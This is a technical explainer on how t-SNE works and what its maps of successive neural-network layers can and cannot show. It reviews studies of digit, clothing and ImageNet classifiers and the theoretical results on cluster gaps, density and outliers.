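Suppose images fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly around one image. Volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so only about 0.1% of the images lie within half the radius of the centre. In an evenly filled flat disc, a quarter of them would. If the map shows the nearest images at the right distances, most of the others must therefore be placed much too far out. In SNE, each of these distant points then exerts a small pull towards the centre, and there are so many of them that they squeeze the map into one crowded mass with no gaps between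 clusters.

One earlier remedy was to add a small constant to the similarity of every pair in the map, which makes dissimilar points repel each other slightly. But if two true neighbours end up far apart, nearly all of their similarity comes from the constant. Moving them a little closer hardly changes that similarity, so almost no force brings them back together.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian in the map with a function that falls much more slowly:

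wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where Z is the sum of w over all ordered pairs

Here yᵢ is the position of image i in the map. The function w has the shape of Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which is where the "t" in t-SNE comes from. Because w declines slowly, it is said to have a heavy tail.

For the four images, a Gaussian with 2σ² = 1 gives values of 0.3679, 0.0183 and 0.0001 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. For w to take the same values, the map distances have to be 1.3, 7.3 and 90. t-SNE would not draw these distances, because it has to fit all pairs at once and also divides by Z. But they show that, with a heavy tail, a moderate distance in the layer can become a very large one in the map.

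The heavy tail doesn't completely remove the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from each other, but in a plane only three can. Li and Mossel (2026) prove in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that for more than three such points, the best possible map puts all of them in the same place. Equal distances in the layer give equal values of p, so a perfect map needs equal values of q, and therefore equal distances between its points. More than three points in a plane can meet that condition only if all the distances are zero.

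### Which errors are expensive

t-SNE looks for map positions that make the values of q as similar as possible to the values of p. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of images. C is 0 when every q equals its p, and positive otherwise. Making q too small affects C very differently from making it too large.

Suppose two images are close neighbours in the layer and account for 1% of its total similarity, but are far apart in the map and account for only a millionth of the total there. Their term in the sum is 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001), or 0.092. The other pairs have slightly too much similarity in the map, which reduces the sum by 0.010 if they share the excess proportionally. The sum is therefore 0.082.

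With the two numbers reversed, the two images account for a millionth of the similarity in the layer, but the map puts them so close together that they account for 1% there. Their own term is almost zero because p multiplies the logarithm and p is tiny. The penalty comes from the other pairs, which account for 99% of the similarity in the map instead of nearly all of it, and it is only 0.010.

The gap between the two penalties widens as the errors get worse. Each further tenfold drop in q adds about 0.023 to the penalty for separating the neighbours, with no upper limit. The penalty for placing dissimilar images together never exceeds about 0.010 in this example, however dissimilar they are.

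This is why t-SNE is better at keeping similar points together than at keeping dissimilar points apart. But the small penalties for placing dissimilar points too close together can add up. If a map laid one class of 200 images on top of another class of 200, it would place 40,000 dissimilar pairs too close together.

### Attraction and repulsion

No formula gives the best positions, so t-SNE starts with a poor map and improves it in small steps. Van der Maaten and Hinton placed all points at random very near the centre and then took 1,000 steps. At each step, the program calculates the gradient of C, which gives the direction of movement that would increase C fastest, and moves each point the opposite way. It also adds part of each point's previous movement, a technique called momentum that speeds up the process.

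Because q = w/Z and all the values of p add up to 1, the objective can be rewritten as

C = constant − Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Z

The constant doesn't depend on the map. The second term gets smaller when similar images move together, and the third gets smaller when all points move apart. Differentiating them gives one sum for each:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ pᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ) − 4 Σⱼ qᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

Since points move against the gradient, the first sum pulls point i towards its neighbours and the second pushes it away from every other point. If p is larger than q, the pair is too far apart in the map and the pull is stronger. If q is larger, the push is stronger. The map stops changing when the forces on every point cancel out, though some pairs may still be too close or too far apart.

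Repulsion weakens faster than attraction as two points move apart. When the distance between them grows from 1 to 10, the attraction falls about fivefold, but the repulsion falls about 255-fold if Z stays the same. Two true neighbours that end up far apart therefore still attract each other noticeably. Van der Maaten and Hinton argue that this helps t-SNE reunite parts of a cluster that separate early on.

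Calculating every force is slow for large sets of images, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. The 70,000 digits of MNIST form about 2.4 billion pairs. Van der Maaten made t-SNE faster with two approximations. The first ignores the attraction between images that are not near neighbours. At a perplexity of 50, each image keeps only its 150 nearest neighbours, three times the perplexity. The second treats a distant group of points in the map as a single point when calculating repulsion. With both, mapping all 70,000 digits took 751 seconds on a laptop, while the original method would have taken days. On sets small enough to test both methods, a nearest-neighbour classifier had about the same error in the map with and without the approximations.

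### Early exaggeration

Moving downhill in small steps can leave the points in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement improves even though a better one exists. A cluster might get stuck on the wrong side of another because the two would have to pass through each other to swap places.

Early exaggeration makes this less likely. During the first steps, the program multiplies every p by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 4 for the first 50 steps. Van der Maaten later used 12 for the first 250, which is now the usual default. The values of q still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are much too small to match the enlarged values of p. Attraction is 4 or 12 times as strong as normal, so neighbours gather in tight clusters. The empty space between these clusters lets them move around more easily as a whole. Van der Maaten found that exaggeration matters more as the number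 of images grows, since a crowded map leaves clusters less room to move.

After this phase, the constant returns to 1 and the clusters expand. Li and Mossel note that exaggeration therefore affects only which local minimum the program reaches and how quickly, not the final objective. In their experiments on artificial data, the map just after the exaggeration phase had tighter clusters than the finished map and looked quite different.

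Mathematicians have proved that early exaggeration pulls the points in each well-separated cluster together, but according to Li and Mossel's review, the proofs assume that the exaggeration constant grows in proportion to the number of points. Standard software sets it to 12 for both 2,000 and 70,000 images. The proofs also describe the map at the end of the exaggeration phase, not after the hundreds of steps that follow. They therefore give the method some support but don't guarantee the same result in published maps.

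### Axes, orientation and units

The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, unlike those of a PCA plot. The t-SNE objective depends only on the distances between points in the map, so rotating, flipping or shifting the map gives an equally good solution. If cats are at the top left in one layer's map and at the bottom right in the next, the move alone is not evidence that the network has changed how it represents cats.

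The units of the map don't correspond to units of activation. If every activation in a layer became ten times as large, the program would set bandwidths ten times as wide to keep the same perplexity, and every probability p would stay the same. A t-SNE map therefore can't show that a layer's activations have all grown by the same factor. Bergam and colleagues point out that adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change the probabilities either.

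### Why new images need a new map

Standard t-SNE gives only a position for each image in the original set, whereas PCA gives a formula that can place any further image in an existing plot. To place a new image, a t-SNE program would have to include it in the calculation, where it could become a neighbour of some existing images and change their bandwidths and probabilities. It would also repel every other point. Hoyt and Owen note that adding points changes the positions of all the others.

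One could fix the old points and move only the new one, but this is a different procedure and could produce a different map from one made with all the images together. Van der Maaten and Hinton planned to train a neural network that turns an activation vector into map coordinates, using the t-SNE objective as its loss. Van der Maaten later wrote that such a network makes the method considerably more complicated. A standard map that compares training images with held-out images must therefore include both sets from the start, as van der Maaten's map of CIFAR-10 did.

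### UMAP

Some studies of layers use UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) instead of t-SNE. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in a plane by attracting linked points and repelling randomly sampled pairs. Böhm and colleagues found that sampling only a few pairs weakens the repulsion, so UMAP maps of MNIST have more compact clusters and more white space than ordinary t-SNE maps, and look like t-SNE maps made with about four times the normal attraction.

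## What t-SNE plots of successive layers have shown

Early plots of hidden layers mostly illustrated that a network worked. Rauber and colleagues cite examples from networks for music, speech and video games. One of the best-known early examples is in *DeCAF* (2013). Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, then drew t-SNE maps of held-out images at the first pooling layer and the second-to-last hidden layer.

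The points were coloured by broad categories, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, because a separate colour for each of the thousand classes would be unreadable. These categories formed clear groups in the later layer but not in the earlier one, although the network was never given the broad labels. The later layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a set of scene photographs that the network had not been trained on.

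Results from linear classifiers give the maps some support. Donahue and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with 30 training images per class. Test accuracy was 63.3% on the output of the convolutional layers, 84.3% on the next layer and 84.9% on the last hidden layer. They didn't fit a classifier to the first pooling layer, so the map is the only evidence that this layer separates the categories poorly. The colours can't show whether any of the 1,000 individual classes had separated.

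### Digits before and after training

In 2017, Rauber and colleagues reported the neighbourhood hit for each t-SNE map, using six neighbours. They made the maps with t-SNE's default settings from 2,000 test images per dataset. They found the neighbours using the two map coordinates rather than the activation vectors, so the hit measures how well the map separates the classes.

| Dataset and network | Layer | Neighbourhood hit in the map | Network's test accuracy |
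|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no network | Raw pixels | 89.12% | |
| MNIST, untrained perceptron | Last hidden | 83.78% | |
| MNIST, trained perceptron | Last hidden | 98.36% | 98.52% |
| SVHN, untrained perceptron | Last hidden | 20.94% | |
| SVHN, trained perceptron | First hidden | 52.78% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, trained perceptron | Last hidden | 67% | 77.38% |
| SVHN, trained convolutional network | Last hidden | 85.02% | 93.76% |
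| CIFAR-10, trained convolutional network | Last hidden | 53.43% | 79.19% |

The untrained network's map of the handwritten digits looked much like the map of the raw pixels, and the hit was only about five points lower. They had expected the network to mix up the digits. The likely reason it didn't is that digits are already fairly well separated as pixels, and layers with random weights preserve much of that arrangement. Class labels can't explain the result, because t-SNE doesn't use them and the network hadn't trained on any. Majhi's untrained residual network likewise left the overlap between CIFAR-10 classes almost the same as in the pixels.

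A t-SNE plot of a trained network that shows clearly separated classes is therefore weak evidence that training separated them, unless it can be compared with a plot of the pixels or of the untrained network. On MNIST, training can account for the rise from 83.78% to 98.36%, but most of the separation existed before training.

The hit before training is much lower for harder images. On SVHN, the untrained perceptron had a hit of 20.94%, while shuffled labels would give a little over 10%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) similarly compares a small convolutional network before and after training, using photographs of cats and cars. The network's pooled features have 16 numbers per image. The classes look completely mixed in the untrained network's map and form two visible clumps after training. The share of points whose nearest neighbour in the map has the same label rose from about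 62% to 78%. Chance would give 50% if the classes are equally large, so the untrained map may contain some class structure that is hard to see.

### The first and last hidden layers

Rauber and colleagues compared the first and last of the SVHN perceptron's four hidden layers. The neighborhood hit rose from 52.78% to 67%. Random variation in the choice of 2,000 images is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise, since the standard error of each value is only about one point. A difference in dimension can't explain it either, because both layers have 1,000 neurons.

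This comparison comes from a multilayer perceptron. For their convolutional networks, Rauber and colleagues extracted only the fully connected layers, so their maps don't show how separation develops through convolutions and pooling. They saw the same improvement between layers in most of the networks they trained. Donahue and colleagues had already published maps with the same contrast between an early and a late layer, although Rauber and colleagues call the finding new. Their more important addition was the neighbourhood hit, because it measured the size of the difference.

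Because the neighbourhood hit was measured on the t-SNE map, part of the 14-point rise could in principle reflect how well t-SNE represented each layer. The hit in the original 1,000 dimensions would settle this, but Rauber and colleagues don't report it. Test accuracy gives some independent support for the last hidden layer, though not for the first, because the output layer is a linear classifier on the last hidden layer and its accuracy works like that of a linear probe there. On SVHN, the convolutional network had both higher accuracy and a higher neighbourhood hit than the perceptron. The two measures agree less well across datasets, since the CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the SVHN perceptron but had a lower hit.

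The hit is below the accuracy in all four networks, and on CIFAR-10 the gap is 26 points. Part of this gap comes from how the hit is defined. An image with four neighbours of its own class and two of another contributes only 67% to the hit, although a majority vote among its neighbours would classify it correctly. A flat boundary can also separate images whose near neighbours are of mixed classes. The CIFAR-10 map therefore does not show that the last hidden layer separates the classes only half the time.

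On MNIST, the perceptron's four hidden layers gave similar maps. The digits were already well separated in the first layer. Later layers made some groups tighter and moved some further from the others, but few images changed groups. This fits the high neighborhood hit of the raw pixels, which left little room for later layers to improve the separation. Rauber and colleagues started each later layer's map from the positions in the first layer's map, which makes points easier to follow but may also make the groups look more stable.

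### Two kinds of every digit

The most useful discovery in these maps was a division within each digit class that nobody had labelled. In the last hidden layer of the SVHN networks, each digit formed two groups, most clearly in the convolutional network. Rauber and colleagues looked at the images for selected points in each group and found that one group contained dark digits on a light background and the other contained light digits on a dark background.

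They suspected that this difference made the task harder than necessary, since it doesn't matter for recognising a digit. To remove it, they converted the images to greyscale, blurred them slightly and applied the Sobel operator. This operator estimates how quickly brightness changes in the horizontal and vertical directions, gₓ and g_y, and replaces each pixel with

√(gₓ² + g_y²)

Squaring the change in brightness removes its sign. In a row of pixels with brightness 200, 200, 40, 40, brightness falls by 160 at the edge, and in the reversed row it rises by 160. Both give the same result, so a dark digit on a light wall and a light digit on a dark wall both become bright outlines.

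With the new images, accuracy on the 26,000 test images rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network. The maps no longer showed two groups per digit, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the perceptron and 1.43 for the convolutional network.

This is stronger evidence than a plot alone, because the map suggested a cause, the images confirmed what the groups had in common, and changing the images removed the groups. The gain in accuracy is less specific evidence, because the Sobel operator also discards colour and gradual changes in lighting. A test that only inverted the dark-on-light images would isolate the effect better. The convolutional network's gain is also small enough that some of it might come from chance differences between training runs.

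Rauber and colleagues suggest that the perceptron gained more because it had more errors left to correct and because a convolutional network can learn filters that work much like the Sobel operator. Other researchers already knew that local contrast normalisation, a different preprocessing step, sometimes improves accuracy on SVHN, but they hadn't justified it by pointing to the two kinds of digit.

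One neuron's responses are further evidence that the groups exist in the layer and not only in the map. Neuron 460 of the convolutional network's last hidden layer responded strongly to dark 3s on a light background, which formed one of the two groups of 3s. It also responded to a 5 on a light background that resembled a 3. Rauber and colleagues coloured the t-SNE map by the neuron's activations, which don't depend on t-SNE.

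### Single points and mixed regions

Points that lie among another class are often images that the network gets wrong. On the MNIST map, a badly written 3 was beside the 5s, and the network classified it as a 5. On the CIFAR-10 map, most of the errors were in a crowded central region where several classes overlapped. One car was in the middle of the trucks and looked much like them. The network's predictions and the images support these placements.

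Another map shows 2,000 SVHN training images, of which the convolutional network misclassified only two. Rauber and colleagues looked at both and found that one was mislabeled. The map made that image easy to find, but a list of the network's errors would have worked as well.

In the same map, two 7s appeared beside a group of 1s, although the network classified both correctly. Rauber and colleagues suggest that the last layer may have overfitted to these two training images, and that the network might mistake similar 7s for 1s in future. The two images do look like 1s, but the rest of the explanation is untested. The researchers also warn against drawing conclusions from a few points, since another t-SNE run may place such outliers differently.

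Comparing training and test images is a better check for overfitting. In the last hidden layer on SVHN, the perceptron's hit was 71.43% for training images and 67% for test images. The gap was larger for the convolutional network, at 93.83% and 85.02%, and the network classified 99.9% of the mapped training images correctly. So the convolutional network classified new images more accurately, but its training map also overstated class separation more.

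### Clothes in a residual network

Hoyt and Owen drew maps at many more depths, including convolutional layers. They followed Fashion-MNIST through a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 through a VGG network, using the same random seed for every map. One network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and the other from random weights. A difference between the two series of maps could therefore come from the pretraining, the network design or the images.

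In the Fashion-MNIST maps, the bags first formed two groups, which merged in later layers. Hoyt and Owen conclude that a network can weaken or even lose structure within a class across its layers. They also plotted histograms of bags and sandals along class-specific projections and inspected the images, so the evidence for different kinds of bag doesn't come from t-SNE alone.

It is harder to show that the network forgot the difference. When the two groups merge in a map, images of both kinds have become near neighbours, but the layer could still contain a small, consistent difference that a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of bag apart could find. The maps therefore support "diminish" better than "forget", and "diminish" also agrees with neural collapse.

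Such groups don't always merge. In the SVHN maps, light and dark digits were still separate in the last hidden layer of Rauber and colleagues' networks. Those maps used test images, which collapse less than training images do. The networks were also much shallower than a ResNet-50, so the groups had fewer layers in which to merge.

Trousers formed their own group in the early layers, while upper-body clothes such as shirts, pullovers and coats were the last to separate from one another. This order makes sense because two trouser legs are easy to recognise even in a small greyscale picture, whereas a shirt and a coat can have almost the same outline.

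The network's confusion matrix, which counts how often it mistakes each class for each other class, partly supports the order in which classes separate in the t-SNE maps. The network mostly confuses upper-body clothes with one another, so these are the hardest classes for the finished network. But the matrix describes only the final predictions, so it can't show that trousers separated at an earlier layer than shirts. The evidence for that comes mainly from the maps.

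### Photographs in a VGG network

Classes separated more slowly in the CIFAR-10 maps. The maps of layers 14 and 18 had no disjoint groups, and cats and dogs stayed joined until layer 56. The last map shows layer 60, so layer 30 is only about halfway through the network. VGG networks have fewer than 20 layers with weights, so this numbering also counts steps such as rectifiers and pooling.

Hoyt and Owen also trained linear probes on the same layers. By layer 18, a probe could classify every training image correctly, although the map had no separate groups. This is weak evidence of separation, because a probe in such a wide layer may be able to fit almost any labels. Accuracy on test images is more informative, and it kept rising until layer 30. The maps and the test accuracy therefore both indicate that separation was incomplete at layers 14 and 18.

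By layer 30 the probe's test accuracy had stopped rising, but cats and dogs were still joined in the t-SNE maps and separated only in later layers. Both results can be correct, because a flat boundary may already separate most cats from most dogs while many of them are still near neighbours. Later layers can then move the two groups further apart without moving many images across the boundary, as happened in the "tunnel" that Masarczyk and colleagues found in VGG-19. The plateau in accuracy alone therefore does not show that the later layers contribute nothing.

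Rauber and colleagues believe that clear visual separation between classes implies an easy classification task, but that poor separation does not imply a difficult one. The second claim fits the VGG network well. The first is reliable only for held-out images, because a network that has memorised random labels can also separate its training images.

The confusion matrix supports the special position of cats and dogs, the two classes the network most often mistakes for each other. Majhi also found this pair hard to separate in ResNet-56, but did not use t-SNE.

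Measurements on ImageNet suggest more generally that similar classes separate late. Doimo and colleagues found two large density peaks at layer 142 of ResNet-152, one consisting of animals and the other of artefacts. By layer 148, smaller peaks had replaced them. Some contained a single class, such as piggy banks or beer bottles, while others still held several similar classes. The researchers computed the peaks directly from the layers' activations, so a two-dimensional map can't have produced this order.

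A probe can also show which classes remain mixed at each layer. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden layers and used the classifiers' mistakes on new images to build a confusion matrix for each layer. They drew the classes as points in a graph, with stronger links between classes that were confused more often. In their convolutional network, linear separability increased steadily with depth. During training, groups of related classes such as animals or trees emerged, and confusion between groups decreased.

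This method tests claims like Hoyt and Owen's about cats and dogs, but it measures separation by flat boundaries instead of near neighbours. The two measures can change at different depths, as they did in the VGG network.

### Why the last VGG map looks so clean

Layer 60 of the VGG network is the softmax output, so each image is represented by ten numbers, which are the network's predicted probabilities. A t-SNE plot of this layer therefore mostly shows the network's predictions. An image that the network confidently classifies as a cat will be near the other images it confidently classifies as cats, whether or not the prediction is correct.

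Softmax also changes the distances between images, which makes groups look tighter. Suppose it gives three images cat probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.01, with the rest of the probability on dog. The first image is then 49 times as far from the third as it is from the second.

The scores before softmax give a smaller contrast. The cat score exceeds the dog score by about 4.6 for the first image and 3.5 for the second, while for the third the dog score is higher by 4.6. On this scale, the dog is about eight times as far from the first cat as the second cat is. Softmax increases that ratio sixfold without changing any prediction. The last map is therefore a poor way to judge how much the final layers with weights separated the classes.

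### Oxen, bison and mislabelled tigers

Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025), in *ChannelExplorer*, built a tool that draws a scatterplot for every layer of a network, and used it to look for groups within ImageNet classes. They tried PCA, t-SNE and other methods, found that t-SNE and UMAP gave the clearest groups, and made UMAP the default because it was faster. Most of their examples come from Inception v3.

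Their plots use one number per filter instead of the full activation vectors. The tool computes this number from the filter's grid of outputs, for example by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The number is large if the filter responded strongly anywhere in the image. Two pictures of the same animal in different positions therefore get more similar numbers, but the plot can't show differences that depend on where something appears.

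With 20 images per class, the class "ox" formed two groups in the last convolutional block, one of muskoxen and one of bulls. Bison also formed two groups, one of animals in cold surroundings and one of animals in warm surroundings. These groups may reflect the snow and grass more than the animals themselves. Cats, ibexes and bighorn sheep did not split into groups.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues then divided both classes, checked the new labels by hand and retrained the last layer with 1,002 classes instead of 1,000. Overall accuracy stayed the same. This is a useful intervention, but overall accuracy is not very sensitive to whether the network can tell the new classes apart, because oxen and bison make up only about two in a thousand images. If the network recognised them but guessed at random between muskox and bull, and between cold and warm bison, overall accuracy would fall by at most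 0.1 percentage points. Accuracy on the four new classes would be stronger evidence.

In another case, some of the 50 pictures labelled "tiger cat" consistently formed a separate group in the network's last three blocks, mixed8 to mixed10. The pictures in this group showed tigers, which are a different class in ImageNet, so their labels were wrong. The two groups also activated different filters, which is evidence from the activations rather than the map. As with the light and dark digits, the colours alone would not have distinguished the groups, because all the points had the same label.

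The tool also runs a clustering algorithm, usually X-means or K-means, on the layer's data before reducing it to two dimensions, and outlines the resulting clusters in the plot. In one example, a point lay far from the rest of its class in the plot but belonged to the same cluster in the higher-dimensional space. In another, two classes overlapped in the plot, but the clustering separated them. These cases show that an apparent outlier or overlap can come from the projection.

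People can also disagree about the layer at which a change happens. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues asked nine graduate students to choose a confusing image in the final plot and trace it back one layer at a time until the confusion became less noticeable. The study used 25 images from five classes. The students' answers varied widely between mixed6 and mixed10, a range that covers much of the later part of the network. The researchers concluded that the tool can suggest a range of possible layers but cannot pinpoint the faulty one.

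## What t-SNE discards about gaps, sizes and outliers

Some groups in the published maps were real, such as the light and dark digits, but ChannelExplorer's plots also showed outliers and overlaps that did not exist in the full layer. Mathematical work on t-SNE explains much of this. The method tends to separate clusters that are far enough apart in the layer, but it discards most of the information about how wide a gap is, how tightly a class is packed, and how far an unusual image lies from all the others.

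### When t-SNE provably shows clusters

The main results in t-SNE's favour concern the early exaggeration phase. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that this phase shrinks each cluster exponentially fast into a small ball. They assume that any two images in a cluster of m images have a similarity of at least

pᵢⱼ ≥ 1 / (10nm)

where n is the total number of images. If every image divided its similarity evenly among its own cluster, each pair would get about 1/(nm), so the condition asks for at least a tenth of an even share.

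Shrinking is not enough, because two clusters could shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start but did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, did, under stricter conditions. Each cluster needs a typical squared distance b such that:

- The cluster is roughly spherical. No two of its images have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and each image has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of b.
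- The clusters are well separated. Images in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two clusters' values of b.

Here γ is a positive number. With γ = 0.1 and 2,000 images, images in the same cluster must be at least 0.95√b apart, and images in different clusters at least 1.33√b apart. If they are, t-SNE with suitable settings has at least a 99% chance of producing a map in which every image is at least twice as far from the other clusters as from any image in its own.

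t-SNE can show classes as separate clusters even when the gap between them in the layer is fairly small. For round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d directions, the means only need to be about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, although each cloud has a radius of about √d. For 512 neurons, d^(1/4) is about 4.8 and √d is about 23.

The theorem requires the number of clusters to be much smaller than the fifth root of n. For ten classes, n must be much larger than 100,000, but maps of layers often contain about 2,000 images. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers none of the ten-class maps described earlier.

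Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on nine datasets, and none met either set. On MNIST, at a perplexity of 30, 65% of the pairs showing the same digit broke Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. This is expected, because at that perplexity each image has an appreciable similarity to only about a hundred of the roughly 7,000 images of its digit. But t-SNE is known for drawing MNIST digits as clear groups, so a map can succeed even when the data break the condition, though the theorem can't then explain why.

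These theorems show that clustered data produce a clustered map, but the converse does not follow. Linderman and Steinerberger write that k clusters in a strongly exaggerated map imply exactly k clusters in the data, but they assume that the data consist of clusters to begin with. Without that assumption, the rule can fail. In *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, Haridas and Murray (2026) ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 5 on 2,000 points spread along a straight line in three dimensions. The map contained many separate pieces, although the line has no gaps.

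### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Even when the clusters are real, the map may not show how well separated they are. The reason is a property of the neighbour probabilities. Suppose we add the same constant c to the squared distance between every pair of images. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) then becomes

exp(−(d² + c) / 2σ²) = exp(−c / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−c / 2σ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities and the perplexity are therefore unchanged at any given bandwidth σ, and t-SNE selects the same bandwidth as before. Since t-SNE uses the activation vectors only to calculate these probabilities, the possible maps are also the same.

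In the earlier example, image A had squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 to images B, C and D. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives:

| Neighbour of A | Distance before | Distance after | Probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 10.05 | 0.952 |
| C | 2 | 10.20 | 0.047 |
| D | 3 | 10.44 | 0.0003 |

At first, D is three times as far from A as B is. Afterwards, D is only about 1.04 times as far, but B is still about 3,000 times as likely as D to be A's neighbour.

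Real activation vectors can have such distances. If we give each image its own new coordinate, equal to √50 for that image and 0 for all others, any two images differ by √50 in two of the new coordinates. This adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Random noise in many neurons has nearly the same effect. If all 4,096 activations in a layer carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise adds about 8,192 to every squared distance, varying by about 2% between pairs. t-SNE ignores the part that all pairs share. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this may be useful for filtering out high-dimensional noise. They ran t-SNE on two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the distances between points became more alike, but the maps still showed two clusters.

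### One map for strong and weak separation

Take two classes whose images all sit at one point per class, with the two points a distance of 1 apart. The silhouette score is 1, the highest possible. Adding a constant to every squared distance lowers the score without changing the map:

| Added constant | Distance within a class | Distance between classes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
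| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.32 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 |

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a well-defined silhouette score, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original's score but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map is possible if the forces on every point cancel. They also prove that a perfectly clustered map, with a silhouette score of 1, can be the best possible map for data with any score between 0 and 1.

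They built such an "impostor" for a real dataset that describes 2,638 cells with 50 numbers each. They multiplied all squared distances by a small factor and added 1 to each, then found points with the resulting distances. The cells in the impostor were almost equally far apart, but its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original map.

The impostor looks poorly separated only on measures that compare the sizes of distances, such as the silhouette score. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours as before, and the neighbourhood hit is identical for any labels. The construction with one new coordinate per image also keeps the old coordinates, so any flat boundary that separated the classes still does.

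A wide gap between cats and dogs in a layer's t-SNE map is evidence that few cats have dogs as near neighbours in that layer, but cats may still be only slightly further from dogs than from other cats. In the earlier 512-neuron example, distances between classes were only about 5% larger than distances within them, and t-SNE could still produce two clear groups. The gap can also double in width from one layer's map to the next without any increase in the distance between the classes.

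Arora and colleagues' proof gives another reason not to measure the gap between clusters. In it, the cluster centres start a small random distance apart and barely move while the clusters shrink around them, so the gap the proof guarantees at the end of early exaggeration comes from the random starting positions.

If PCA reduces the layer before t-SNE runs, the invariance is no longer exact. Each new coordinate in the example varies for only one image, so PCA may discard most of them and partly undo the shift. Bergam and colleagues tested the PCA step on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds and still found series of datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

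### Why a class looks tight

The size of a group in the map is no more reliable than the gaps, because t-SNE adapts each image's bandwidth to how densely the images around it are packed. Suppose the group of cat images shrinks to a hundredth of its width from one layer to the next without changing shape, and no other class is close enough to provide neighbours in either layer. The cats' bandwidths shrink by the same factor, so the shrinkage doesn't make t-SNE draw the group smaller.

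Once the classes are far apart, a t-SNE map can fail to show most of the within-class shrinking in neural collapse, although separation fuzziness would show it.

For the same reason, a compact group of trucks beside a sprawling group of birds doesn't show that the trucks have more similar activation vectors than the birds. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* notes that t-SNE and UMAP are known to fail to capture differences in density and to exaggerate differences between clusters.

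### Similar data with different maps

Shift invariance also means that any two t-SNE maps of the same number of points can come from almost identical datasets. For example, one dataset might produce a map with two clusters, and another a map with ten. If we shrink all the distances in both datasets and then add 1 to every squared distance, neither map changes, but all the squared distances are now close to 1, so the datasets are almost identical. Bergam and colleagues prove that the difference between them can be as small as we like.

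In one demonstration with 200 equidistant points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced t-SNE maps with strikingly different shapes. The changes were chosen deliberately, so random noise of the same size would not usually create ten neat clusters. But activation vectors in wide layers can be nearly equidistant, and small systematic differences then determine the whole map. Two successive layers can therefore have very different maps even if the distances between images have barely changed.

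Adding a single point can also remove clusters from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues mapped 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE drew two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of all the others, the two clusters disappeared. A PCA plot barely changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

The damage comes from the geometry of high-dimensional clouds. If a cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 directions, two of its points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cloud's centre. When the two clouds' centres are close together compared with these distances, a point added midway between them becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. t-SNE then assigns much of each point's similarity to the added point, which leaves less to hold each cluster together. At a perplexity of 1, it assigns all of it to the added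 point. For that case, Bergam and colleagues constructed two datasets, with silhouette scores of 0 and 0.42, that have exactly the same possible maps once the extra point is added.

Nobody would normally add such a point on purpose, but a network can produce a similar one, such as the plain image that was a near neighbour of most others in ResNet-152. Doimo and colleagues didn't test how that image would affect a t-SNE map, but because it is a near neighbour of images from many classes, it could make the classes look more mixed than they are. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, although several could still change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

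### Unfamiliar images

If we pass a photograph of a shoe through a network trained on digits, t-SNE has to place the shoe near something, even if its activation vector is extremely far from those of all the digits. So if the shoe's point appears among the 7s, we can't conclude that the network treats the shoe much like a 7.

The four images on a line show why. D is 3 units from its nearest neighbour, A, and its neighbour probability for A is 0.95. Moving D 1,000 units away at right angles to the line adds 1,000,000 to each of its squared distances, which leaves its neighbour probabilities unchanged. A's neighbour probability for D falls from 0.0003 to zero, but their combined similarity is still about 0.12, so D is attracted to A as strongly as before.

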